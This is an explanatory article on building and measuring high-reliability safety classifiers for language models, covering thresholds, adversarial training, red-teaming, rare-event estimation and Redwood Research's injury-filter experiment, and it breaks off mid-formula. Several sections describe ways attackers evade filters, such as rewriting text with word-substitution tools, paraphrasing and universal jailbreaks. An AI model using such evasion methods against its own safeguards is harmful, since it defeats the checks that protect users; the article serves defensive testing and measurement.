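# Standard machine learning practice and adversarial methods for high-reliability classifiers

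## What is a high-reliability classifier, and what counts as standard practice?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and ordinary mail. A safety filter for a language model (a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text) sorts users' requests, or the model's answers, into harmful and harmless. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and all of them make mistakes. These mistakes are usually tolerable. An advertisement that gets past a spam filter wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. But if a filter exists to stop a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon, a single miss could do harm that no number of correct decisions would make up for.

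A high-reliability classifier must almost never fail. Developers can try to build one by applying standard machine learning carefully, with good data, clean labels, a capable model and sound tests. They can also have people or programs search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, then train it on those inputs. This search takes extra resources, and researchers disagree about how much it improves reliability.

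### High-stakes reliability

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) defined the goal precisely in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, where they built a filter that screened fiction for physical injuries. In their definition, a high-stakes setting has both a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure. High-stakes reliability means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the ordinary task well. Without the second requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a filter could avoid every catastrophic failure by blocking everything.

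The definition assumes that a person can recognise a catastrophe in any example they look at during training, but that people can't look at every example in deployment. A developer might pay labellers to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions, so the classifier has to be right about inputs that no person has checked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines reliability as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed. High reliability requires more than this everyday sense of the word, because an attacker does not keep to those conditions.

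Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. A classifier with three nines on harmful inputs would still let one in a thousand through. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said that academic work on attacks against image classifiers might typically report something like 50% of images still correctly classified under attack. His own team wanted as many nines as it could get, at least on ordinary inputs.

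### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier usually produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the input is to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks every input that scores above it. Two rates measure the filter's errors. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks.

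Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives and raises false positives. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on classification, warns against a threshold of 0.5 when one type of error is worse than the other or one class is much rarer, and both conditions apply to a safety filter.

A hypothetical filter receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are harmless. It behaves as follows at two thresholds.

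| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harmful inputs that pass | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmless inputs blocked | 990 | 49,500 |
| Share of all inputs sorted correctly | 99.8% | 95.0% |

The lower threshold catches 950 more harmful inputs and blocks 48,510 more harmless ones, about 51 for each extra harmful input it catches. Five out of every six inputs it blocks are harmless. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a filter that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate, and the setting with 99.8% accuracy lets through twenty times as many harmful inputs as the setting with 95.0%.

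Which threshold is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and that depends on the application, not the model, according to course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Ziegler and colleagues could use thresholds near 0.002, at which their filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, because their story generator could write another sentence. Someone whose legitimate chemistry question gets blocked has no such easy alternative.

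Moving the threshold changes which requests the filter blocks, but not the scores it gives them. If the filter gives a dangerous request a score of 0.0001, the request will pass at any threshold that still lets ordinary users through. To catch it, the operator needs a classifier that scores it higher relative to ordinary requests.

### Three kinds of hard input

Even at the lower threshold 50 harmful inputs get past the invented filter, and the remedy depends on how they came to be there.

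Some inputs will be rare cases from the usual distribution, which is the mix of inputs a classifier receives and how often each kind appears. Suppose one kind of harmful request makes up one input in a million. A training set of 100,000 inputs drawn at random from the same traffic will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten, but a service that handles 100 million inputs will receive it about a hundred times. Those requests would then be new to the classifier, even though the distribution has not changed since training and nobody is attacking.

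Natural distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment data that no attacker caused. For example, users adopt new slang, or a company launches its product in a country whose language barely appears in the training data. Inputs that were rare or absent become common, and the error rate that the developer measured before the shift no longer applies to current traffic.

An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for one that the classifier gets wrong. Its frequency in ordinary use hardly matters, because the attacker supplies it on purpose. At the lower threshold, a typical harmful request has a 1 in 200 chance of passing the hypothetical filter. If a person with no skill sends 200 fresh requests, each with that same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker can also learn from earlier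 refusals, and in an adaptive attack he designs his attempts around what he knows of the defence.

Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the filter passes a harmful input *x* and 0 if it blocks it. In ordinary use, the false negative rate is the average of *e*(*x*) over the usual mix of harmful inputs, including rare cases. After a natural shift, it is the average over a different mix. Against an attacker, the relevant measure is the largest value of *e*(*x*) over all the harmful inputs the attacker can write, which is 1 if the filter passes even one of them. The average can fall a long way while this maximum stays at 1, so researchers also measure how long an attacker needs to find a miss.

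The three kinds of input differ in how they reached the filter, though their wording may be identical. The same odd sentence is a rare case if a user types it by accident, but an adversarial example if a user found it after an afternoon of trying to fool the filter.

### Standard practice

Standard practice covers the training, data and evaluation choices that need no one to search for inputs that break the model. The main ones are these:

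- Data collection means gathering, cleaning and formatting examples that resemble what the classifier will meet.
- Label checking means having more than one person judge an example and settling their disagreements, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their test data with two labels each and a third to break ties.
- Rebalancing means showing the model the rarer class more often than it really occurs, so that harmless examples do not swamp the harmful ones.
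- Augmentation means adding altered copies of existing examples, such as paraphrases, that keep the same correct label.
- Choosing a pretrained model means starting from a network that has already learned from a large body of general data, and picking a good one.
- Tuning means trying different training settings, and early stopping means halting the training once results on set-aside data no longer improve.
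- Ensembling means training several classifiers and combining their scores.
- Threshold setting means choosing the score at which to block according to what the two errors cost.
- Held-out evaluation means testing on examples that the model has not trained on, since leaked test questions inflate the result.

These practices do not all fix the same errors. Rebalancing cannot help with a type of request that is missing from the training data. A better pretrained model might, because it may have learned about the subject during pretraining. Held-out evaluation does not directly improve the classifier, but a developer needs it to tell which of the other practices worked.

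### Adversarial training and red-teaming

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them, usually over several rounds. Each round attacks the newest version of the model, since inputs that caused earlier failures may no longer do so. *ReSI* (2026) describes an automated loop for language models. Several attack methods turn requests from a pool into attacks on the current model, and the system keeps the attempts that produced an unsafe response to use in the next improvement. The case for adversarial training, as Ziegler and colleagues state it, is that training on the attacks pushes the model away from catastrophe if they sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. If coverage is poor, the model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen.

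Coverage is much easier to specify in some problems than in others. Most research on image classifiers restricts the attacker to tiny changes that leave the correct label the same, so a program can generate thousands of failures. An attacker trying to get past a text safety filter can write anything. A program can rewrite a harmful passage until the filter accepts it, but a person then has to check that the new version is still harmful. Ziegler told Filan that if a model could do that check reliably, the developer should have used it as the classifier. Finding failures therefore tends to need human labour, even when machines do most of the writing.

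Red-teaming means assigning people or programs to find a system's failures. It began outside AI. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes it as originally a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking, which security specialists later adopted. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic now use it regularly in evaluation. Red-teaming produces a record of failures but does not itself change the model. The developer may respond with adversarial training, a lower threshold, or a decision not to release. The record depends partly on what the organisers counted as harm, so two careful red teams can report quite different findings about the same system.

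### Where standard practice ends

Almost every developer retrains a classifier on its past errors, so the boundary between standard practice and adversarial training is less obvious than the definitions suggest. The distinction depends on whether someone searched for the errors. If a filter misses some harmful requests in ordinary use and a reviewer notices them in a routine sample of the logs, retraining on them is standard practice, since it is just delayed data collection. If someone went looking for inputs that would fool the filter, retraining on those inputs is adversarial training. This is true even when an outside attacker did the searching and the developer only found the successful inputs in the logs, because the inputs still came from a search.

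Augmentation with known attack styles falls between standard practice and adversarial training. For example, a developer might apply published ways of disguising a request to thousands of ordinary training examples, without ever checking which disguises beat the current model. The procedure is plain augmentation, but it relies on other people's earlier search for those disguises. It is better to report the resulting gain separately, because assigning all of it to either category overstates what that category contributed.

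There is also a practical reason for the separation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten safety filters and found that the best one on known attack patterns was not necessarily the best on unfamiliar prompts. It advises organisations to test with adversarial prompts held out from training and not to rely on published benchmark scores. A developer who adds known attack styles to the training data and then tests on those same styles will learn very little about how the classifier handles new ones.

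Active learning is another borderline case. The developer trains several classifiers, finds the unlabelled examples on which they disagree, and pays people to label those first. This is a kind of search for likely errors, but it only selects from inputs that ordinary data collection has already supplied. Nobody writes inputs to defeat the model, so active learning is closer to standard practice. A program that writes new inputs to provoke disagreement would count as an adversarial method.

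### Competence or a lasting gap

How much effort a developer should put into searching for failures depends on why classifiers fail. Ziegler told Filan that most failures of AI systems at the time happened because the systems were "too dumb", with too little training or too little capacity. He expected such failures to become less common as systems improved, but he expected failures in which a capable system pursues the wrong aim to grow more worrying. If most failures come from a lack of competence, as this view holds, better data, cleaner labels and larger models will fix most misses, and adversarial training is an expensive way to get more training examples.

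The opposing position is that worst-case failures persist however much average accuracy improves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, leans this way, and its best evidence comes from the board game Go. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Go should favour the defender, since Go programs are built to withstand an adversary. Still, the essay concedes a good deal to the competence view. It lists incompetence among the main reasons systems are currently vulnerable, notes that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting, and reports that pretraining makes image classifiers more robust to attack.

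Later work has not settled the matter. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR.AI, asked whether scale combined with simple defences is sufficient. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) called the earlier record uncertain, because more data and larger models had helped in computer vision but superhuman game-playing systems had remained vulnerable to simple attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public attack competition, found little or no consistent link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much of its normal score each model lost under controlled disturbances. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, which favours the competence view. However, two models one point apart on a capability index differed more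 than tenfold in their losses on one benchmark.

Some of this disagreement may come from treating the three kinds of hard input as one. Competent practice could fix most failures on rare cases and many of those caused by natural shift, yet still leave many that an attacker could find. Ziegler and colleagues took a similar view of their own filter, which they thought a larger model would probably have improved substantially but left in qualitatively the same situation. The positions differ most clearly in what they predict if equally skilled attackers spend equal hours on two classifiers, one of which makes far fewer errors on ordinary traffic. The more accurate classifier should be much harder to break if failures come mostly from incompetence, but should take roughly as long to break as the other if the gap is lasting.

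## How can a very low failure rate be measured?

The direct way to measure a filter's false negative rate is to run the filter on harmful inputs drawn at random from the traffic it will face and count the misses. This works well for a weak filter. But a filter that misses one harmful input in 10,000 will usually miss none in a test of 1,000, and so will a filter that is five times better. The tester then has to work out how high the false negative rate could still be after a test with no misses.

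### The rule of three

Suppose a filter misses each harmful input with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it catches all *n* inputs in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, the tester looks for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, because a filter with any higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It leads to the following sample sizes:

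| Rate to rule out | Harmful inputs needed, with no misses | Random inputs needed if 2.4% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 125,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1.25 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 125 million |

These are minimum sample sizes. A single miss raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4,700 harmful inputs to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. A filter also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of no misses on 3,000 inputs. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

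Public safety benchmarks are far smaller than this. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 313 prompts. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts would give no harmful answers on StrongREJECT 73% of the time. The largest set the paper reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and finding no harmful answers there rules out only rates above about 1 in 700.

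The rule also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the traffic of interest. Three thousand paraphrases of 50 requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests. And a reader can't apply the rule without knowing *n*. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results in AI developers' own documents. It points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention may not even mean that no failures occurred.

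The calculation also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it is invalid if a tester checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule based on an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The bound is on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure not yet seen, and testing can stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. The method still needs inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

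### Two misses against three

Comparing two good classifiers is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Ziegler and colleagues tested versions of their injury filter on 100,033 new story snippets, 2,447 of which described injuries. The best versions missed two of these (0.08%) and the worst missed three (0.12%). The exact 95% interval is about 0.01% to 0.30% for two misses and about 0.03% to 0.36% for three, so the test gives almost no information about which version is better.

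To find out how large a test would need to be, suppose that the true rates really are 2 and 3 in 2,447. Testers usually ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. For small rates and independent samples, each classifier then needs about

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

harmful items, which comes to about 96,000. If 2.4% of inputs are harmful, finding that many means labelling about 4 million random items per classifier, 40 times the size of the original test. At that size the expected result is about 78 misses against 118.

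Running both classifiers on the same items reduces the labelling needed to compare them, because only the items on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the better classifier misses only items that the worse one also misses. They then disagree on one in 2,447 harmful items, and the better classifier is right each time, so six disagreements are enough for significance. A test with about 19,000 harmful items, or 800,000 random ones, has an 80% chance of producing at least six. If the two classifiers miss entirely different items, the requirement stays near 96,000, although both can be tested with the same labels. Classifiers trained on mostly the same data probably share many of their misses, so the actual requirement should lie between these two figures.

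The precision of any such estimate depends mainly on how many misses the test finds. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for safety-related uses, gives the sample size needed to estimate a small failure probability *p* to within *d* as *n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² *p*, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 50% of its value takes about 154,000 harmful inputs, which would contain about 15 misses. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 3.8 million inputs, which would contain about 384 misses.

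### Wrong labels set a floor

All of these calculations assume that the test labels are correct. In a test of 100,000 inputs, 2,400 of them harmful, labellers who wrongly marked one in 1,000 of the harmless inputs as harmful would add about 98 false "harmful" labels. A perfect filter would pass all 98 inputs, and the test would count them as misses, giving the filter a false negative rate of 3.9%. No filter could show a lower rate on this test unless it repeated the labellers' mistakes, and this minimum is nearly 50 times the rate Ziegler and colleagues were trying to measure.

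The tester can remove this floor by rechecking every apparent miss, since there are only about a hundred. It is harder to fix the opposite mistake, where the labellers mark a harmful input as harmless. If the filter passes that input, the test counts the decision as correct. To find these cases, the tester would have to recheck tens of thousands of inputs on which the filter and the labellers agree. The mislabelled inputs may well be the subtle ones that matter most, because people and filters can overlook the same things.

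Wrong labels are common even in well-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of them. A program compared each label with a model's prediction and flagged the labels that looked wrong. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, and on average 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.12% for QuickDraw's sketches. The rate was 2.9% for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

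These estimates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample from the image collection ImageNet, they also rejected 16% of the labels that the program had not flagged, which raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of these cases, the image fitted two labels equally well. Harm labels have the same problem, since careful people can disagree about whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

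Label errors can also favour the wrong classifier. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the labels hardly changed the overall order. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last came first. The stronger models had apparently learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. Two highly reliable filters differ on few items, and a large share of those may be mislabelled, so the comparison could favour the filter that better reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

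Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tried to clean tests well enough for a perfect score to be possible. They took all or part of 15 older benchmarks, gave every question to several leading language models, and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected the benchmarks' wrong answers, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they removed 26 and corrected one. The average number of model errors on that sample fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On SVAMP, a simpler maths set, it fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

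Almost every model that Vendrow and colleagues tested in early 2025 still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, and some of these mistakes were systematic. For example, when asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Researchers had tended to attribute the last few percent of errors to bad labels, which made such failures easy to overlook. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning method misses any bad question on which every model agrees with the official answer.

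### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Even with perfect labels, nobody can label enough random inputs to measure a rate of one in a billion. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that failures this rare can still appear regularly once a model is in public use. One way to reach them is adaptive multi-level splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted to neural networks. It needs a distribution of inputs to sample from and a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure, with zero or above meaning that it does. With their main settings, the method works as follows:

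1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score them.
2. Set a level that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the 1,000 survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. The steps follow the original input distribution, so the result is a fresh sample of inputs above that level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new sample until the level reaches zero.
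6. Multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If each of six rounds keeps 10% of its sample, and 40% of the last sample are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. No step required the program to observe anything rarer than one in ten. If no failure exists, the level might never reach zero, so the program stops when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum.

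Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had shown that 172 of 500 properties had at least one violating input and the rest had none. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion inputs found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, in around three seconds per property instead of three minutes.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested similar techniques for measuring filters like theirs. As with automated attacks, a splitting search over text might drift towards sentences that the filter correctly scores as safe, so a person or a second model would have to check the sentences it finds.

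*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids editing text by applying splitting to a model's internal activations. The event it studies is simple. The model ranks one particular word or word fragment as the most likely continuation, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In tests on very small models, the new estimator was usually more accurate than the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a safety team might reasonably prefer. The new estimator also depends on a fitted model of ordinary activations, and any error in that fit carries over into the result.

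Other methods from 2026 search for rare outputs instead of rare inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. With 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

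Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a fifth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

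*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and periodically moves its sampling budget to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. However, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling and splitting cause many failures during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is a serious concern for an agent that can act outside the laboratory, though a minor one for a filter that scores text inside it.

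### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A tester can also estimate the risk of rare failures without observing any. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries might produce no bad responses, but some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others. The researchers use the highest of these to predict the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

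The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for a wide range of distributions the highest scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the original test had a probability above 0.01%.

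Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests, forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

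Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer, but not to distinguish two filters whose failure rates differ by a third. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can change its slope, and the researchers never extended it beyond about a thousandfold. A developer could presumably extrapolate a filter's lowest scores on harmful inputs in the same way, if the next million inputs resemble the first thousand.

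### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Every method so far estimates an average over some distribution of inputs, which reveals little about the worst input an attacker could find. Suppose one odd phrasing always gets past a filter, but ordinary users write it only once in a trillion harmful requests. A random test of 3 million harmful inputs would have about a 3 in a million chance of including it. A perfect rare-event estimator would correctly report a failure rate of one in a trillion for ordinary use. But an attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it every time, so his success rate is 100%.

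Webb and colleagues said of their own method that, with an effective adversary, the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who do not adapt to the model. A larger sample would not help, because attackers choose their inputs after seeing how the filter behaves, so no one can sample those inputs in advance.

Researchers therefore measure how much effort an attack takes, for example by the average time to find a failure. Ziegler and colleagues added up the hours their contractors spent attacking each classifier and divided by the number of successes. They assigned classifiers at random each day, so that every version faced roughly equal effort and the contractors had time to learn its weaknesses.

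Measuring how long attackers take to succeed requires far less work than random sampling. Suppose a success takes an average of half an hour against one classifier and an hour against another. About 25 hours of attack on each would produce roughly 50 successes on the first and 25 on the second, which is enough to detect the difference with 80% power if successes occur at a steady rate. Finding 50 misses by random sampling, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, would take 50,000 harmful inputs. The rule of three also applies, so if attackers spend 100 hours without success, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is three per 100 hours.

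That bound holds only for those attackers, with those tools and that much practice. Giving the contractors a tool that suggested word changes cut their average time against one unchanged classifier from 20 minutes to 13. The steady-rate assumption is also doubtful, because attackers learn. The first success may take weeks and the next a few minutes, and if the first is a universal jailbreak, the average time per success afterwards hardly matters. For a filter that must never fail, the time to the first serious failure is more informative, but it is much harder to estimate precisely because each attacker or team provides only one such number.

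The other common measure is the number of failures per thousand attempts, often reported as an attack success rate. It suits automated attacks, where a program can easily make thousands of attempts. But the rate depends heavily on how attempts are counted. If each try independently succeeds 1% of the time, an evaluator who allows 30 tries per task and counts a task as a success if any try works will report 26%. The developers' documents in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* count attempts differently. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result counts tasks with 30 tries each, and a Gemini report allows between 5 and 30 tries depending on the task.

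The rate also depends on which requests the testers chose and on who or what judged the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the comparisons are not like for like. For example, the same filter can have very different rates against a thousand low-effort attempts and a thousand expert ones.

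Both measures are therefore much better for comparing classifiers than for certifying a single one. If the same attackers, with the same tools and rules, spend equal time on two filters in random order, most of these dependencies affect both filters alike, so the ratio between the results is meaningful. Time is usually the better measure for human attackers, because it reflects the effort an attack takes and does not change when they split their work into more attempts. Neither measure gives the probability that a filter will fail in deployment, which depends on who decides to attack it and how long they persist.

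## What did adversarial training add in the injury classifier experiment?

Ziegler and colleagues developed their injury filter in a project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). They hoped to use adversarial training to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never wrote an injury into a story. Ziegler later described this aim under his forum name, dmz, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* (2022). He thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The project fell well short of this, but the team compared classifiers with and without adversarial training, on both ordinary text and deliberate attacks, so the results help to show what that training adds.

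### The task and the baseline classifier

A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The filter had to reject the fourth sentence if it introduced a physical injury to a person or an animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death. The filter also had to reject a sentence that revealed an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The team chose this task because people can recognise an injury without special training and fairly small models can do the task acceptably well.

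The stories came from about 300 gigabytes of fan fiction. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which the team trained further on the stories. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model with 304 million parameters. Its baseline training set had 166,210 snippets, each with a three-sentence prompt and a generated continuation. About 10% of the snippets were injurious, compared with 2.4% in a random sample, because the researchers had used simple word rules to find violent passages. For example, "sliced" was a good sign of an injury if the passage mentioned a sword and no food.

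Ziegler and colleagues treated snippets that labellers marked "Unsure" as injurious in training, and repeated injurious snippets up to five times to balance the two classes. For each version of the classifier, they trained 25 models with different learning rates and random seeds, then kept the one with the fewest misses. These steps are standard practice, but the team also trained every version with SiFT, which slightly perturbs the inputs to make a model harder to fool. They describe SiFT as a form of virtual adversarial training, so even the baseline did not rely solely on ordinary methods.

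### Three rounds of attacks

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds, using a different method each time, and added the results to the training data.

| Round | Source of the snippets | Added to training | Share injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote them unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased | GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded the manual examples | 12,514 | 21% |
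| Tool-assisted | Contractors rewrote violent snippets with software that suggested word changes | 4,904 | 62% |

In the manual round, contractors typed a snippet into a web page and saw the classifier's score. They could submit the snippet once the score fell below 0.05, if they believed it still described an injury. Other people then labelled the submissions and found many of them harmless or doubtful, which is why the injurious share is only 46%.

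Paraphrasing produced many more examples from the same human effort. GPT-3 wrote many versions of each manual example, and the researchers kept only those the classifier accepted, until they had five to ten for each original. People still had to label the results, since a paraphrase often no longer described an injury. Ziegler and colleagues think the method helped mainly because people can check a snippet faster than write one.

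The tool-assisted round took the most work. The software highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested plausible replacements. At first, an adversarial example took about 13 minutes to produce. Partway through, the team retrained the classifier on the examples collected so far, and the time rose to 22 minutes. About 3,040 of the 4,904 snippets were injurious, so at those rates contractors would have spent roughly 650 to 1,100 hours on the round.

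The team compared four classifiers: the baseline, one that added the manual examples to its training data, one that also added the paraphrases, and a final one that also added the tool-assisted rewrites. All four trained on 166,210 snippets, because the researchers deleted a random original snippet for each adversarial one they added. The adversarial rounds supplied 18,910 of the final classifier's training snippets, or about 11%.

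### Ordinary text and the very low threshold

The four classifiers performed almost identically on ordinary text. The last column below shows estimates, from an early version of the paper, of how often the generator and filter together would still output text describing an injury.

| Classifier | Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | False positive rate | Preferred over unfiltered text | Estimated unsafe outputs |
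|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% | 0.0030% |
| + manual | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% | 0.0049% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% | 0.0034% |
| + tool-assisted | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% | 0.0022% |

All four classifiers had low miss rates because their thresholds were very strict, between 0.0017 and 0.0021. At 0.002, the filter blocks any sentence it rates as having more than a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious. Such strict thresholds were practical because the system used rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps writing new sentences until one passes. After 100 failed attempts, the system stopped and output nothing.

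To find out how strict the filter could be, the researchers collected pairs of continuations for the same prompt and asked contractors which was better. They could then calculate, for any threshold, how often filtered text would beat unfiltered text, counting ties as half a win. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that filtered text would win at least 48% of comparisons, where 50% means no loss of quality. A fresh test on 5,000 prompts produced the 49.2% to 49.6% win rates in the table, so the filter may have reduced quality slightly, by less than one comparison in a hundred.

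The filter rejected about a quarter of random snippets but 50–60% of the sentences proposed during rejection sampling. The difference comes from violent prompts. If a prompt ends with a character falling off a cliff, most natural continuations involve an injury, so the system has to sample repeatedly. Sampling ran out of attempts on 4 of the 5,000 prompts with the baseline classifier and on 13 with the final classifier.

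Repeated drawing also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake, so its false negative rate does not directly give the share of unsafe outputs. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the generator's continuations of a prompt are injurious, that the filter misses a fraction *m* of those, and that it wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of harmless ones. The sentence that finally gets through, if the system keeps drawing until one does, is injurious with probability

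*qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))

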